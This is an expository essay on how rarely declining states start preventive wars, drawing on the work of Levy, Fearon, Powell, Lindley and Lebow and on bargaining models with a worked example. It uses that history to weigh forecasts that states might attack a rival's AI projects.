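# How rare preventive war is, and what that says about attacks on a leading AI power

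## What is a preventive war, and why would a declining state start one?

A preventive war is one that a state starts because its leaders expect its power to fall relative to a rival's and would rather fight now than fight or give way later. The idea goes back at least to Thucydides, the Greek historian who traced the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. According to Walker's *Strategies of Prevention* (2008), Thomas Fuller first used the term in 1639, in a history of the Crusades.

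Taken at face value, the reasoning for preventive war applies to almost any leading state with a faster-growing rival. Each year of delay makes a later fight harder, so the prudent course is to attack early. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, described this as the advice strict power politics would give, but pointed out that power shifts have led to war only some of the time. Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, notes that Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century, and that American presidents did not attack the Soviet Union, or later China, to stop them from building nuclear weapons. The reasoning does not explain why most declines pass without such a war.

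The puzzle matters now because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang forecast in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI and will act to disable a rival's AI projects before the rival can dominate them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that fear of being overtaken could make war more likely. But Burdette and Demelash judge in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms.

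### Prevention, preemption, limited strikes and opportunism

Decline here is relative. Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, pointed out that a state whose strength is growing can still have a reason for preventive war if its adversary is growing faster. Citing the same article, Silverstone (2003) notes in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* that a state may want to fight early even if it expects to stay ahead, since a later victory would be less certain and require greater sacrifices. Japan's war against Russia in 1904 is an example of preventive reasoning. Japanese leaders feared what Russia could do in East Asia once it had finished the Trans-Siberian Railway.

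In a preemptive war, the attacker believes that the other side is about to strike. Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967 is a standard case. Levy called preemption a tactical response to an immediate threat, and prevention a strategic response to a long-term one. A preemptive attacker targets existing forces that are getting ready to move, while a preventive attacker wants to stop the rival from creating new ones. A preemptive attacker may well prefer peace and attack only because it thinks peace is already lost, whereas a preventive attacker wants the war, in the sense that it would call it off only in return for concessions the rival is very unlikely to make.

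A state that wants a preventive war may still wait for its rival to move first. On Levy's reading of 1914, which follows the historian Fritz Fischer, German leaders wanted a war to halt Russia's rise but insisted that Russia mobilise before they did. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, worried about Britain's reaction and about the German Social Democrats, who he thought would vote to fund only a defensive war. The order in which armies moved can therefore mislead, and Levy argued that nobody can classify such a case without evidence of the leaders' aims.

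Politicians also blur the two terms. The administration of George W. Bush spoke of "preemption" when it argued for war against Iraq in 2002, although Silverstone found that most supporters of that war acknowledged the threat was not immediate. Other cases really are hard to classify. When a hostile coalition is forming, the threat becomes more immediate as the coalition nears completion, so a preventive attack gradually becomes a preemptive one. Levy considered Frederick the Great's opening of the Seven Years' War in 1756 a borderline case of this kind. The distinction still matters a good deal in estimating risk. Levy cited the strategist Richard Betts, who thought that for most of the nuclear age the likelihood of preventive war had been close to zero and that of preemption considerably higher.

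A preventive strike is more limited than a preventive war. The Royal Australian Air Force defines it as military action to keep an adversary from acquiring a capability to attack, and Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 fits that definition. The motive can be the same as in a preventive war, but the planner has other factors to weigh. Levy lists how likely the strike is to destroy the capability, how soon the target could rebuild it, and how the target would respond. If the target responds with force, the strike can become a war.

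A state can start a war of opportunity without fearing decline. Frederick invaded Austrian Silesia in 1740 because the province was valuable and Austria looked weak after its ruler died. A rough test for telling such a war from a preventive one is whether the attacker would still have had its reason to attack if it had not expected to decline, as Frederick would have. Levy drew the same distinction, noting that the rewards of victory can tempt a state into war whether or not its power is falling.

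### Levy's account of the motive

In a 1987 article, Levy thought it more useful to ask how strong the preventive motive was in a given decision than whether a given war was preventive. He defined the motive as leaders' belief that their state's military power and potential are falling relative to a rising adversary's, together with their fear of the consequences.

He treated this motive as an intervening variable, which is a link in the middle of a causal chain. Power shifts, leaders come to see the shift and fear it, and some of them go to war. The chain can break if leaders miss a real decline or expect it to reverse, or if they see it and choose another response. They fear both defeat in a later war and a long run of concessions to a rival whose demands keep growing. Formal bargaining models build on the second fear, because a rising state cannot commit to being generous once it is strong.

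Levy argues that the strength of the motive depends on four expectations, one of which is how fast the state will decline. Leaders cannot know how far a rival will eventually pull ahead, so they treat the speed of the decline as a clue to the final gap. A fast decline also leaves them less time to rearm, find allies or come to terms with the rival. Levy observed that as this time runs out, their situation increasingly resembles that of a state considering a preemptive attack.

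Leaders also consider how far behind they expect to fall. A slightly stronger rival can press for slightly better terms, and a far stronger one can almost dictate them. Some thresholds, such as getting a nuclear weapon, matter more than the overall balance of power. A nuclear-armed Iraq would still have been much weaker than the United States, but American officials expected that it could have done far more harm to them in any later Gulf war. Leaders also ask whether the gap will last. British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's gains to be temporary, and Levy thinks this expectation was the critical reason they chose appeasement.

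The case for attacking also depends heavily on how likely a later war is. Suppose, hypothetically, that a state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today and would have a 50 percent chance in ten years. If war is certain to come, fighting now improves its odds by 20 percentage points. If the chance of a later war is only one in four, there is a three in four chance that attacking today starts a war the state would never have had to fight. The rival might still use its new strength to extract concessions without a war, so waiting has risks too, but the case for attacking is far weaker.

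Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death, but he also said that no government which regarded war as inevitable would be so foolish as to let the enemy choose the moment. Walker calls him ambivalent, but the remarks are consistent if the case for preventive war depends on whether war really is inevitable. Bismarck doubted that anyone could know this, saying that he could not look into Providence's cards. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff in 1912, had no doubt that war was unavoidable, and he wanted it soon. Levy took "inevitable" in such statements to mean very probable, and thought that this kind of fatalism was critical in Berlin and Vienna before 1914.

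The fourth expectation is the probability of winning now with acceptable losses. It explains why weak states seldom attack strong ones to halt their rise. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the notable exception, and its government expected to be even worse off if it waited. Levy's hypothesis that better odds make an attack more likely holds only over a middle range of odds, because the leaders of an overwhelmingly stronger state feel no immediate threat and have little reason to act. The odds also depend on other states. German generals in 1914 were confident that they could win a war against Russia alone for years to come, but they feared that by 1917 they could no longer beat Russia and France together.

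Levy added that different governments will give the same four expectations different weight, partly because of their attitudes to risk. In psychological experiments, people facing a certain loss often take a gamble that is worse on average, which suggests that leaders who think decline is certain may accept a war they would otherwise refuse. The strategist Bernard Brodie, by contrast, thought it quite unlike politicians to risk everything now for a speculative gain far in the future. An elected leader faces the consequences of a war at once but can leave the consequences of delay to a successor. Levy gives weight to both points but, given the experiments, thinks preventive war is more tempting than Brodie allowed. The experiments don't test heads of government deciding whether to start a real war, so the size of the effect on those decisions is unknown.

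Domestic trouble can also push a state toward preventive war. Before 1914 the Austrian chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, saw national divisions splitting the army and feared that its Slav soldiers would soon stop fighting for Germans and Magyars. He saw the empire's internal decay and its military decline as one problem, and an early war as the answer to both. In such cases it is hard to tell how much of a decision came from fear of a rival and how much from fear of trouble at home.

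### How a common motive can produce few wars

The preventive motive is not necessary for war, since states also fight for territory, out of opportunism, or because they expect an imminent attack. It may be necessary for a particular war without being enough to cause it. Levy's example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956. Egypt had bought arms from Czechoslovakia the year before, which were likely to increase its strength suddenly, but Israeli leaders also believed that a second round of war was coming anyway and had at first failed to get arms from France or the United States. Levy writes that he cannot think of a war in which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself.

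Germany before the First World War shows how often the motive for preventive war can appear without a war following. The elder Moltke advocated preventive action against France in 1867 and against Russia in 1887, and Bismarck blocked such demands several times. German soldiers pressed for preventive war again in the crises of 1905, 1909 and 1912, and the government turned them down each time. By 1914 the pressure had become much stronger, and political leaders who knew little about military planning tended to defer to the army. At least five episodes of pressure therefore preceded the one that ended in a general war. The comparison needs some care because most of the people who wanted war in the earlier episodes could not order it, though that is also one reason a motive may not lead to war.

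Timing is another. While the rival is still weak, the declining state could win easily, but it can only guess how far it will fall behind and whether war will follow. By the time the danger is clear, victory is doubtful and would take a harder war. Levy's four expectations therefore tend to be strongest at different times, and leaders may be sure of both the threat and their ability to defeat it only briefly, or in some declines never.

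Leaders can also respond to decline by building up arms, looking for allies, or trying to revive the economy that pays for the army. Levy suspected that great powers are reluctant to trust allies with their long-term security, because alliances shift with personalities and domestic politics and leave the source of the threat in place. Walker, who studied how Britain, Russia and the United States dealt with rising challengers from 1816 on, found that declining states preferred non-military responses and rarely did anything likely to cause an armed conflict. When Britain was losing ground to Japan, for example, it formed an alliance with Japan. Three is a small number of countries from which to draw a general rule, though each history covers about a century or more and several rivals.

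Finally, how rare preventive war is depends partly on how "preventive" is defined. Historians have found preventive reasoning in many decisions for war over nearly three thousand years, so counting every war in which it played some part gives a long list. If Levy is right, the motive has never been enough by itself to cause a war, and a definition that required this would exclude every case. Levy compromises by using the label for wars in which prevention was the primary cause, so historians must judge how much each cause mattered in each case.

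## Why does bargaining theory predict war when power shifts quickly?

A state that fears decline has a reason to fight, but the rising state is still weak and would rather make a deal than be attacked before its growth pays off. It could make concessions now and promise more for later, which would spare both states the losses of a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, objected that most arguments about preventive war don't explain why the two states fail to strike such a bargain. His own explanation, which Powell (2006) generalized in *War as a Commitment Problem*, is the standard theory of why fast power shifts lead to war.

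Fearon set aside leaders who misjudge the harm war will do or who leave others to bear it. He thought such leaders mattered, but he wanted to know whether and how rational leaders acting for the state as a whole could still end up fighting.

### The deal that both sides prefer

Suppose two players have $100 to share. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each. Both do better with any split that gives each more than $30 than by fighting. Many such splits exist because a deal saves the $40 they would together spend on a fight.

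The same holds when one side is stronger. If state A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost A and B a and b (as shares of what is at stake), both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b. This bargaining range has a width of a + b, so a change in p moves it without shrinking it. A state whose chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3 must expect worse terms, but at every moment there are terms both sides prefer to war. Fearon concluded that a power shift cannot by itself explain a war between rational states.

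Fearon's argument assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their state's survival, and that the states can divide whatever they are disputing. The second assumption seems doubtful in some cases. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, was set off by a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which two princes could not share. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, but he doubted that it often did, since states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. Powell argued that even if the prize is indivisible, the two sides could draw lots for it, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize. On this view, indivisibility is a form of the commitment problem, and only two real obstacles to a deal remain.

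### What can block the deal

One obstacle is private information. If both players in the example are sure they would win, each values a fight at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies them both. Rational leaders with the same facts should not disagree like this, so each must know something that the other does not. They could tell each other, but both have an incentive to bluff, which makes honest statements hard to believe. Before the war of 1904, Japan's army was better than Russian leaders thought. They had no reason to believe Japan if it said so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made a Japanese victory less likely.

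Powell thought that scholars had relied too heavily on this explanation. In the usual models of private information, a state that knows exactly what would satisfy its rival always concedes it, however much that is. Britain behaved differently in 1939. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia that March, British leaders became surer of what Hitler wanted and less willing to let him have it, so better information brought war closer. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east. Hitler was also unsure what Britain would do, and Powell admitted that no one can prove the two countries would have fought with full knowledge of each other. But he thought the German air offensive of 1940 was hard to explain by uncertainty.

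The other obstacle is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if neither side is hiding anything. No court or police force can hold a state to its promises. A rising state may sincerely offer to be moderate, but once it is stronger it can get better terms by threatening war. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to fighting, but both know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

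Levy described two fears, defeat in a later war and a long run of concessions, and only the second is part of Fearon's model. The declining state expects that it would later give way rather than fight, so it attacks now to avoid the peace it would have to accept. Fearon's illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have had a great deal of leverage over the United States, which relied on oil, even though it would not have invaded. The argument holds even if the rising state is not unusually greedy and the declining state reads its intentions correctly.

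The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept harsher terms, the rising state would gain nothing by demanding them, and the declining state would have no need to fight now. But that threat is not credible, because once power had shifted, fighting would be worse for the declining state than accepting the terms.

Fearon applied this to Germany and Russia in 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would act more aggressively in the Balkans and threaten Austria-Hungary's stability. Russia had reason to promise restraint because it did not want to be attacked while it was rearming. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one. Fearon thought a promise of restraint was so plainly unenforceable that it was not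 worth proposing. He did not claim that this problem alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and their fear of Russia's growing power made them more willing to risk being wrong.

### Powell's general condition

The commitment problem explains how a power shift can lead to war, but not how big the shift has to be. Powell's answer applies whenever two sides share a stream of benefits, neither can commit to how it will act in the future, and each can use force to lock in an expected share permanently, though doing so destroys some of the total. He had found the same structure in models of coups and civil wars.

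To keep the peace, the rising state has to offer the declining state at least as much as the declining state could get by fighting today. The most it can offer is all of today's benefits plus a share of future benefits. That share is limited to what the rising state could not take by force once it is stronger, because it will not settle then for less than it could get by fighting. If the whole offer is worth less than a war today, the declining state attacks.

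Let W be the value of fighting now to the declining state, B the value of the whole stream of benefits, and R the value that the rising state could secure by force in the next period. Today's benefits are worth 1, and δ (between 0 and 1) is the weight each side gives to the next period compared with this one. There is war if

W > 1 + δ(B − R).

Powell rearranges this to show that war follows when the rising state's power grows by more in a single period than the surplus that peace would save.

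In Powell's model of preventive war, fighting destroys a fraction d of the benefits. If states care almost as much about the future as the present, the rising state's chance of winning must jump by more than d/(1 − d) in one period for the model to predict war. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the jump must exceed 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, even a jump from certain defeat to certain victory would not be enough.

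Powell showed that the same condition explains some wars that look quite different. Preemptive war is one example, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. A concession can also shift power if it includes something of military value. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use the advantage to press for more. Fearon later found that states can avoid war over such concessions if they can hand over territory in small enough pieces. The danger comes from territory, such as a mountain pass or a river line, that changes the military odds all at once.

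### A worked example

A simpler version of the model shows what the declining state compares. There is a prize of 1 in each period, and a war decides who gets it from then on. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1 and a later war with probability p2. War costs it c in every period. All values are averages per period, so fighting now is worth

p1 − c.

If it waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize. That period has a weight of 1 − δ in the average, and everything afterwards has a weight of δ. From the second period on, the rising state makes the demands, as in Fearon's model, and leaves the declining state only as much as a war would then be worth to it. That is p2 − c, or nothing if p2 − c is negative. Waiting is therefore worth at most

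(1 − δ) + δ × max(p2 − c, 0).

The declining state attacks if the first value is larger. In the cases below, p1 is 0.6 and δ is 0.9, so the first period counts for a tenth of the total.

| Later chance of winning (p2) | Cost of war (c) | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can yield | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.19 | War |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.415 | Peace |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Peace |

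In the first case, the declining state's chance of winning halves. Getting the whole prize for one period adds 0.10 to its average, and the 0.10 per period it can expect afterwards adds another 0.09. The total of 0.19 is far less than the 0.40 it can expect from fighting. If war also costs the rising state 0.20, fighting is worth only 0.20 to it, so a permanent even split would leave both states better off than war. The rising state cannot commit to that split, because after one period the declining state will accept as little as 0.10.

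The second case has the same costs but a drop of only five points. The rising state can now prevent war, but it has to give up 85 percent of the first period's prize to make waiting worth as much as fighting for the declining state.

In the third case, the cost of war prevents fighting. The declining state would expect to lose more than it gained from a later war, so the rising state can take everything from the second period on. Half of the first period's prize is enough to keep the declining state from fighting now, because a war now would be worth almost nothing to it. With a fall from 0.6 to 0.3, only a cost of about half the prize or more prevents war. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), which extends the standard model to trade barriers, likewise finds that such a war is avoidable only if the declining state's war cost is high enough. A moderate cost does little to prevent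 war, because it makes fighting now less attractive but also weakens the declining state's later threat to fight, which lets the rising state concede less.

How the model counts the losses from war also matters. Fearon's version subtracts them once, so they become trivial next to an endless future if states are patient enough. Powell preferred to have war destroy part of the benefits in every period, so that the losses stay significant however patient the states are. The example does the same.

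Speed matters because the rising state can concede no more than the current prize in each period. If the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 takes six periods, at five points each, the rising state can concede enough at every step to keep the peace. But Powell's condition is sufficient for war, not necessary, and *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) shows that slow but persistent shifts can also lead to war.

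Patience makes war more likely here. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95 in the second case, waiting is worth at most about 0.38 to the declining state, so it attacks. The rising state makes its one large concession at the start, and the more the declining state cares about the future, the less that concession is worth compared with the years of bad terms that follow.

The outcome also depends heavily on who makes the offers. If the declining state could make them after the shift, it could keep the whole surplus. In the first case, with war still costing the rising state 0.20, the declining state would then get 0.50 per period instead of 0.10, and it would choose peace. It would choose war only if its later chance of winning fell below about 0.13. Powell's general condition accounts for this outcome, the best one for the declining state, so any shift that meets the condition leads to war no matter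 who makes the offers. Fearon's version gives the surplus to the rising state, so war follows from much smaller shifts.

### What the model assumes

Besides giving the rising state the power to make demands, the worked example rests on these assumptions:

- Each state has a single decision-maker who counts the gains and losses of the whole country. Powell also sketched a model without this assumption, in which a ruling faction fights because victory would help it stay in power.
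- Both sides know how large the power shift will be and when it will come. The shift arrives from outside the bargaining, for example because one economy grows faster than the other.
- War is decisive. The winner gets the prize in every later period, and the loser never recovers enough to challenge the result.
- There are no third parties. Nobody joins the war, enforces a settlement, or gains on the two states while they fight.
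- The two states cannot bargain over the growth itself. Fearon pointed out that a rising state could have reason to give away some of its new strength if that would prevent an attack. In the classical European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains.
- Staying armed costs nothing. Powell examined this separately, because a state may prefer war to an endless and expensive peace even if power is not shifting. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

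## How do researchers count preventive wars, and wars that never happened?

Bargaining theory predicts war when power shifts quickly enough, and testing that prediction requires counting preventive wars. Researchers' counts differ because they define preventive war differently. Some call a war preventive if the attacker's leaders said they feared decline, and others if data show that the attacker's relative power was falling. A stricter definition requires that fear of decline mattered more than any other reason for attacking. Calculating a rate also requires counting the times when a preventive war could have happened but didn't, which are much harder to find than wars.

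### What makes a war preventive

Levy raised a problem with the term "preventive war" in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008) and returned to it in 2011. The term names an event by its cause, so it already contains an explanation of the war. Levy would rather call prevention a strategy or a cause than a type of war, but he kept the phrase because it is short and other scholars use it.

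Researchers still have to decide whether each war counts as preventive, which depends on how broadly they define the term. Levy's narrow definition requires a shift in military power. Jonathan Renshon's, from 2006, covers action against any grave threat to national security, including a loss of prestige. The historian Paul Schroeder would add wars to rescue an international order that is about to break down. Definitions this broad increase the count, and Levy objects that they make it harder to tell causes apart.

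Evidence about motives has its own biases. Fear is a more respectable reason for war than greed, so a count of preventive wars based on leaders' public statements will probably include some wars of conquest. Private papers are better evidence, but scholars tend to find in them the motives that their own theories predict.

Using measured power trends avoids that problem but creates others. The usual measure is an index from the Correlates of War project, a long-running database on wars and national strength. The index combines total and urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, troop numbers and military spending. Levy points out that such figures capture gradual change but miss sudden jumps. He lists four shifts that arguably led states toward preventive war but that the index captures poorly: the Trans-Siberian Railway, Russia's army and railway reforms before 1917, the Czech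 arms sale to Egypt in 1955 and Iraq's nuclear programme. A rule based on the index will therefore miss some wars that leaders started out of fear. It will also wrongly count some wars as preventive, because a state whose index is falling may go to war for an unrelated reason.

### Lindley's survey of 79 wars

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, used existing databases to classify wars instead of judging the motives for each one. He studied the 79 interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 that caused more than 1,000 battle casualties. The databases recorded who attacked and which states were "revisionist", meaning that they wanted to overturn the status quo. If a state that was content with the status quo attacked a revisionist one, Lindley inferred that it had acted out of fear, either of an imminent attack or of a shift in power. The databases don't record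 how imminent a threat was, so his figures count preemptive and preventive wars together.

Fifteen wars, or 19 percent, clearly fit the rule. Lindley excluded 53 others in which a revisionist state attacked a contented one. The remaining 11 were ambiguous because both sides were revisionist in nine and neither was in two. Counting all 11 gives an upper limit of 26 wars, or 33 percent.

Lindley's best estimate is that 23 wars, or 29 percent, were preventive. He reached it by comparing the attackers' strength. In the 15 clear cases of preventive war, the attacker had on average 45 percent of the two sides' combined power, compared with 70 percent when a revisionist state attacked a contented one. Attackers in the 11 ambiguous wars averaged about 52 percent. A mix of eight preventive attackers and three revisionist ones would produce that average, so he added eight wars to the 15.

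This step is weak because it relies on Lindley's assumption that states acting out of fear are usually the weaker side, since they cannot choose when to fight. A preventive attacker wants to fight before it loses its advantage, and Levy thinks weak states seldom attack stronger ones to stop their rise. The power figures may show that these attackers were not picking easy targets, but that doesn't mean the attackers feared decline.

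The databases also give different initiators for 22 of the 79 wars. One lists the side that first attacked in strength, and the other lists the side that took the first military action of any kind, including a threat. Using one database gives 15 clear cases and using the other gives 17, but only nine wars are on both lists. The longer list includes the Second World War, with Poland as the state that acted first, and leaves out Japan's attack on Russia in 1904. Lindley thought the choice of database hardly mattered because the totals are so close, but they are close mainly because the six wars lost by switching to the longer list are offset by the eight gained.

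Lindley accepted that his rule produces some odd results. It includes the Vietnam War, for example, because the United States attacked and North Vietnam was the revisionist side. He left such cases alone to avoid being accused of adjusting the data, and he hoped that errors in each direction would balance. The rule overcounts preventive wars by including preemptive ones, and it undercounts them by leaving out states that both feared decline and wanted to change the status quo, as Austria-Hungary did in 1914.

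He also found that the share of wars that were clear cases rose from 15 percent before 1901 to 30 percent after 1945. The number of clear cases rose only from five to seven, which is too small a change to show a trend, and Israel started three of the seven.

### Counts based on motives

Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War* (2010), did judge each war separately. He used historical studies to code the motives of the attackers in wars since 1648 that caused at least 1,000 deaths and involved at least one great or rising power. His total is 93 or 94 wars, depending on the passage, out of about 150 interstate wars in the period. Some attackers had more than one motive, so he recorded 107 motives:

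| Motive | Times coded | Share of motives |
|---|---|---|
| Standing (rank and honour among states) | 62 | 58% |
| Security | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% |
| Other | 7 | 7% |

Lebow's security category would include preventive wars, but it also covers preemptive wars and any war to preserve a state's territory, independence or regime. Its cases include the first coalitions against revolutionary France, the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, and Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, which is much more plausibly preventive than the other two. By his classification, preventive wars make up at most about a fifth of the wars in the data, and probably a good deal less.

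Lebow's results call for some caution because he was testing his own theory that states mostly fight for standing. He tried to offset this by favouring other motives in doubtful cases. For 1914 he coded security and standing equally, although he thought standing was the main motive. The two motives are still hard to separate, because a state that expects to lose power usually expects to lose rank as well. Some of the wars that Lebow attributed to standing would be preventive under Renshon's definition.

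Lebow also acknowledged that security looks less important in his data because he coded only the states that started wars. The states they attacked were very concerned about security. If a frightened state provokes its rival into attacking first, a count of attackers' motives can leave out that fear. Lebow sometimes looked beyond who formally moved first. He treated Prussia as the real initiator of the 1870 war, for example, because Bismarck had goaded France into declaring it.

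Dan Reiter used a similar method to count preemptive wars in his 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*. He looked for wars that began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. He found three among 67 interstate wars between 1816 and 1980, or under 5 percent: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

Subtracting Reiter's three wars from Lindley's 23 doesn't give the number of preventive wars, because the two lists don't match well enough. Only the Six-Day War is a clear case on both. Lindley's rule excludes the First World War, and in his data Korea is a single war that North Korea started, so China's decision to enter it does not appear. Reiter required a particular fear to be the main cause, while Lindley inferred fear from the kinds of states involved.

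### Five wars under three rules

Five wars already discussed show how much the choice of rule matters. The first column of answers below shows whether fear of decline played a documented part in the decision to attack. It follows Levy's account for four of the wars and, for Vietnam, Lindley's remark that many analysts would hesitate to call it preventive or preemptive. The next column applies Lindley's rule, which treats the side that first attacked in strength as the attacker. The last shows whether fear of decline would have been enough to cause the war by itself, and Levy knows of no war where it would have been.

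| War | Fear of decline played a part | Contented state attacked a revisionist one | Fear of decline was sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and Russia, 1904 | Yes | Yes | No |
| First World War, 1914 | Yes | No | No |
| Israel and Egypt, 1956 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vietnam, 1965 | No | Yes | No |
| Six-Day War, 1967 | No | Yes | No |
| Rate | 60% | 80% | 0% |

The two rules differ more than the gap between 60 and 80 percent suggests, because they give the same answer for only two of the five wars. If the attacker is instead the side that took the first military action of any kind, Lindley's rule gives 20 percent, and only Vietnam still counts.

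The five wars are not a sample from any larger set, so none of these percentages measures how common preventive war is. But the larger counts depend on the same judgements.

### Counting the wars that did not happen

All the figures so far are shares of wars, but a leader who wants to know how dangerous a power shift is needs the share of power shifts that end in war. Collier and Mahoney's *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996) discusses the warnings that qualitative researchers had received about selection bias, which is easy to introduce when studying preventive war. Suppose a historian studies ten preventive wars and finds a rapid power shift before every one. Such shifts would be extremely dangerous if there were only 12 in the period but a weak warning if there were 500, and the historian can't tell which is true by studying only the wars.

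Lindley noted that a large share of wars can still be a small number if wars are rare, and he declined to say whether his total was high. His best estimate of 23 wars is about one every eight years. It also equals about 1 percent of the roughly 2,300 entries in the database of military disputes he used, many of which were only a threat or a show of force.

Calculating a rate requires a denominator, the number of opportunities for preventive war, and researchers have to decide what counts as an opportunity. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise counting cases without war only if war was possible. Luxembourg, for example, has lost power relative to many countries without being able to attack any of them. Including such cases would inflate the denominator and push the rate toward zero.

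The difficulty is deciding when preventive war was possible. If nuclear weapons make it impossible between two states, researchers should leave those pairs out, which raises the rate among the remaining cases. But whether nuclear weapons have that effect is one of the things researchers would want to learn from the data. *Appendix F*, a methodological note on choosing negative cases, adds that the principle suits theories that sort cases into types better than theories about probabilities. Most claims about preventive war are about probabilities, because they hold that decline makes war more likely.

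Researchers can define an opportunity for preventive war by measured decline. Walker compared each of his three countries with four rivals on the Correlates of War index. He then checked whether policymakers had feared the rival, to exclude declines that nobody noticed. He also recorded responses on a scale from doing nothing, through concessions and coercive diplomacy, to war, which separated near misses from indifference. Without checks like these, using measured decline tends to make the rate of preventive war too low, because it counts slow or harmless shifts that gave no one a reason to fight. It can also miss the sudden shifts that frightened leaders most.

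A rival's new weapon is easier to date than ordinary economic decline, but it is also much more alarming, so a rate based on weapons programmes will probably be too high for power shifts in general. There are also few cases. *Striking First*, a 2006 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, counted only two nuclear states at the time that had become nuclear in the previous two decades. The rate also depends on what counts as an attack. Neither Israel's Osirak raid nor its 2007 strike on a Syrian facility was a war, so a data set with a threshold of 1,000 deaths would record both cases as peace.

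The remaining option is to count the times leaders are known to have discussed an attack. *Striking First*, which covers preemption as well as prevention, describes such cases in its appendixes and finds that American leaders had occasionally considered attacking first but had almost never done so. This method has the advantage of counting only cases in which someone at the time thought war was possible. But it leaves out declines in which war looked so unattractive that no one raised it, as well as discussions that left no record or that historians have not yet found. Both omissions make the denominator too small and the rate too high. Mistaking routine staff planning for a serious proposal can have the opposite effect.

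Germany's rate of preventive war from 1867 to 1914 depends heavily on what is counted. If we count its soldiers' calls for preventive war, there were five refusals and one war, a rate of 17 percent. If we count years, the rate is one in 48, or about 2 percent. If we count rivals, it is 100 percent, because Germany went to war with both France and Russia. Even 2 percent is probably too high as a guide to other countries. Historians have searched the German archives so thoroughly because Germany went to war in 1914, and a country whose generals talked about preventive war for 50 years but never fought one would have attracted much less attention.

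### Peace bought under threat

Some power shifts may have stayed peaceful only because the rising state made concessions to prevent an attack. A list of wars leaves out these cases, just as it leaves out cases in which the declining state never considered attacking. Counting wars can therefore miss preventive motives that were strong and changed the outcome.

North Korea in 1994 is a possible example. American officials debated a preventive strike on its nuclear facilities. That October, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme, and the United States promised it fuel oil and help with new reactors in return. It is hard to say how much the threat of a strike contributed, since the United States also made concessions. Researchers who count wars will code the case as restraint, though those counting preventive threats might well code it as a success.

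When a rising state avoids war by making concessions, counting the case as restraint by its rival makes the preventive motive look weaker than it was. This doesn't distort a forecast of war as long as future rising states are as able and willing to make concessions as past ones were. If they are less so, because the dispute is over something hard to divide or because they don't realise that an attack is coming, the historical rate of preventive war will be too low as a forecast.

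The size of this bias is unknown, partly because researchers have rarely looked for it. Levy observes that most case studies focus on the state that might attack. They give much less attention to whether the rising state feared an attack, tried to appease its rival, or tried to delay a conflict until it was stronger.

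## Is war more likely when a rising state catches up with the leader?

To estimate how often war follows a shift in power, researchers can list every case in which one state drew level with another in measured power and count how many ended in war. Most work of this kind tests power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958). He argued that major war is most likely when a rising state catches up with the leading one. He expected the rising state to attack, though people often cite his theory as evidence for preventive war, in which the leading state would attack first.

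### How power transition theory works

Organski thought the strongest state builds an international order whose rules favour itself and its partners. A state that becomes powerful later had little say in those rules and may want better terms. If it is dissatisfied, it may go to war to complete its rise and rewrite the rules, but a content state can overtake the leader peacefully.

In Organski's theory, the danger comes near parity, because the challenger has to wait until it has a fair chance of winning. A preventive attacker's odds are best early, while it is still well ahead, and it may strike even a rival that has no complaint about the current international order.

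Later researchers in this tradition defined parity as the point where the challenger has 80 percent of the leader's power, but researchers have not agreed on when war comes. In 1958 Organski expected the challenger to attack shortly before it overtook the leader. In *The War Ledger* (1980), he and Jacek Kugler concluded that it attacked after overtaking the leader. By 2000 their colleagues were reporting that the risk of war rises before the challenger overtakes the leader and falls afterwards.

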